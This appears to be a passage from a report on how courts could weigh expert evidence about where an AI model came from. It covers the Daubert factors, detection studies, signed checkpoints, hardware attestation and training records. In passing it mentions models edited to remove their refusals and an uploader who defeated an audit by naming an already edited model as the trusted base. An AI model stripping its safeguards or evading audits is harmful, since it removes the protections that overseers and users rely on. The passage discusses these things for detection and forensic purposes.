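In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Judges often use the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision from 1993:

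- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether other specialists have been able to review it in publications
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether specialists in the field generally accept it

Judges can weigh these factors as the case requires. Some state courts still use an older test that depends on general acceptance alone.

Testing and error rates vary widely among the published methods:

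| Question for the expert | Study | Models tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which base does the model come from? | Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 derivatives, 107 unrelated pairs | None |
| What was the LoRA's rank? | Liang and colleagues | 31 LoRA fine-tunes | Small, but no test on models made in other ways |
| Has someone removed its refusals? | Hurtado | 57 edited and 37 benign models | On unfamiliar families, 10% of edited models missed and 11% of benign ones flagged |
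| Which teacher wrote its training answers? | Rawat and colleagues | 19 students made for the test | 5 false identifications with the true teacher absent and a threshold set on other teachers |
| Which of the five methods did the maker use? | None | None | Unknown |

An expert on origin is in the best position, even with samples this small, because some findings hardly need a measured rate. If thousands of large tensors are identical bit for bit to another company's, or if the base weights predict every row of a rank-one change, the opposing expert can repeat the calculation and will get the same answer. The experts can then dispute only whether something other than copying or orthogonalization could explain the result.

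Experts would have more trouble showing standards and general acceptance. Singular value decomposition and file hashing are uncontroversial, but experts have no agreed procedure for choosing a noise floor, a set of control models or a cut-off for similarity. Two sides can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same cosine similarity, as Upstage and its accuser did. A court that looked only at general acceptance would probably admit the arithmetic more readily than an opinion about how the maker trained the model.

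An expert can reduce these risks by testifying to the narrowest finding that helps the case. "The released matrices equal the base plus a rank-16 change, apart from rounding" is safer than "the defendant trained a LoRA", because compressing a full fine-tune can also produce a rank-16 change. The narrower statement is enough under most licences because it shows that the model was derived from the base, though neither statement shows that the defendant acted knowingly.

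The expert should also save the files, their hashes and the download dates before anyone complains in public. Reaper's code and HonestAGI's analysis of Pangu both disappeared from the sites where people first found them, and a judge can't assess a comparison that the other side can't repeat.

### Signatures, hardware attestation and training records

A signed checkpoint would remove much of the uncertainty about the base model. The publisher computes a hash of each weight file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files are the ones the publisher released, because changing even one weight changes the hash. A signature would stop the trick that defeated Hurtado's audit, in which an uploader named an already edited model as the trusted base.

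Makers of derivatives could extend the chain by listing the hash of the model they started from, describing what they did and signing the result. The signature proves who made the statement, and an examiner can test part of it. If a maker declares a rank-16 LoRA on a signed base, subtracting that base should leave a rank-16 difference. However, the scheme relies on makers taking part, and a dishonest one can leave the derivative unsigned or omit its parent. Signing would help most where a buyer or platform refuses unsigned models.

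Hardware attestation could go further, because the evidence comes from the chip rather than the maker. A suitable processor can sign a statement of which program it ran. For training, the statement would have to link the hashes of the base model, the code and the data to the hash of the finished weights. It would then show the method directly, and could also record the amount of computation, which is needed to apply the EU threshold.

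Current work falls short of that. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, and controlling where a model runs is a different task from recording how someone made it. Attestation also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with the millions of models already on public sites.

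For those models, training records are the main alternative. A court can order parties to a lawsuit to hand over settings, logs, intermediate checkpoints and bills for rented computers. These records can show what the weights do not, including what text the maker trained on, how much computation the training took and whether the maker knew where the base came from. But hobbyists may never have kept records, anonymous uploaders may be impossible to find, and an accused company has a motive to alter its records.

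Released weights can help expose altered records because other people already have copies of the files. A log that describes a single rank-16 LoRA can't be the full history of a model whose difference from its declared base has hundreds of singular values above the noise floor. If the company supplies intermediate checkpoints, an expert can resume training from one with the recorded data and settings and check whether the weights move towards the next. Differences in hardware and software may prevent an exact match, but a forger would still need a series of checkpoints that behaves like a real training run and ends at the published weights.
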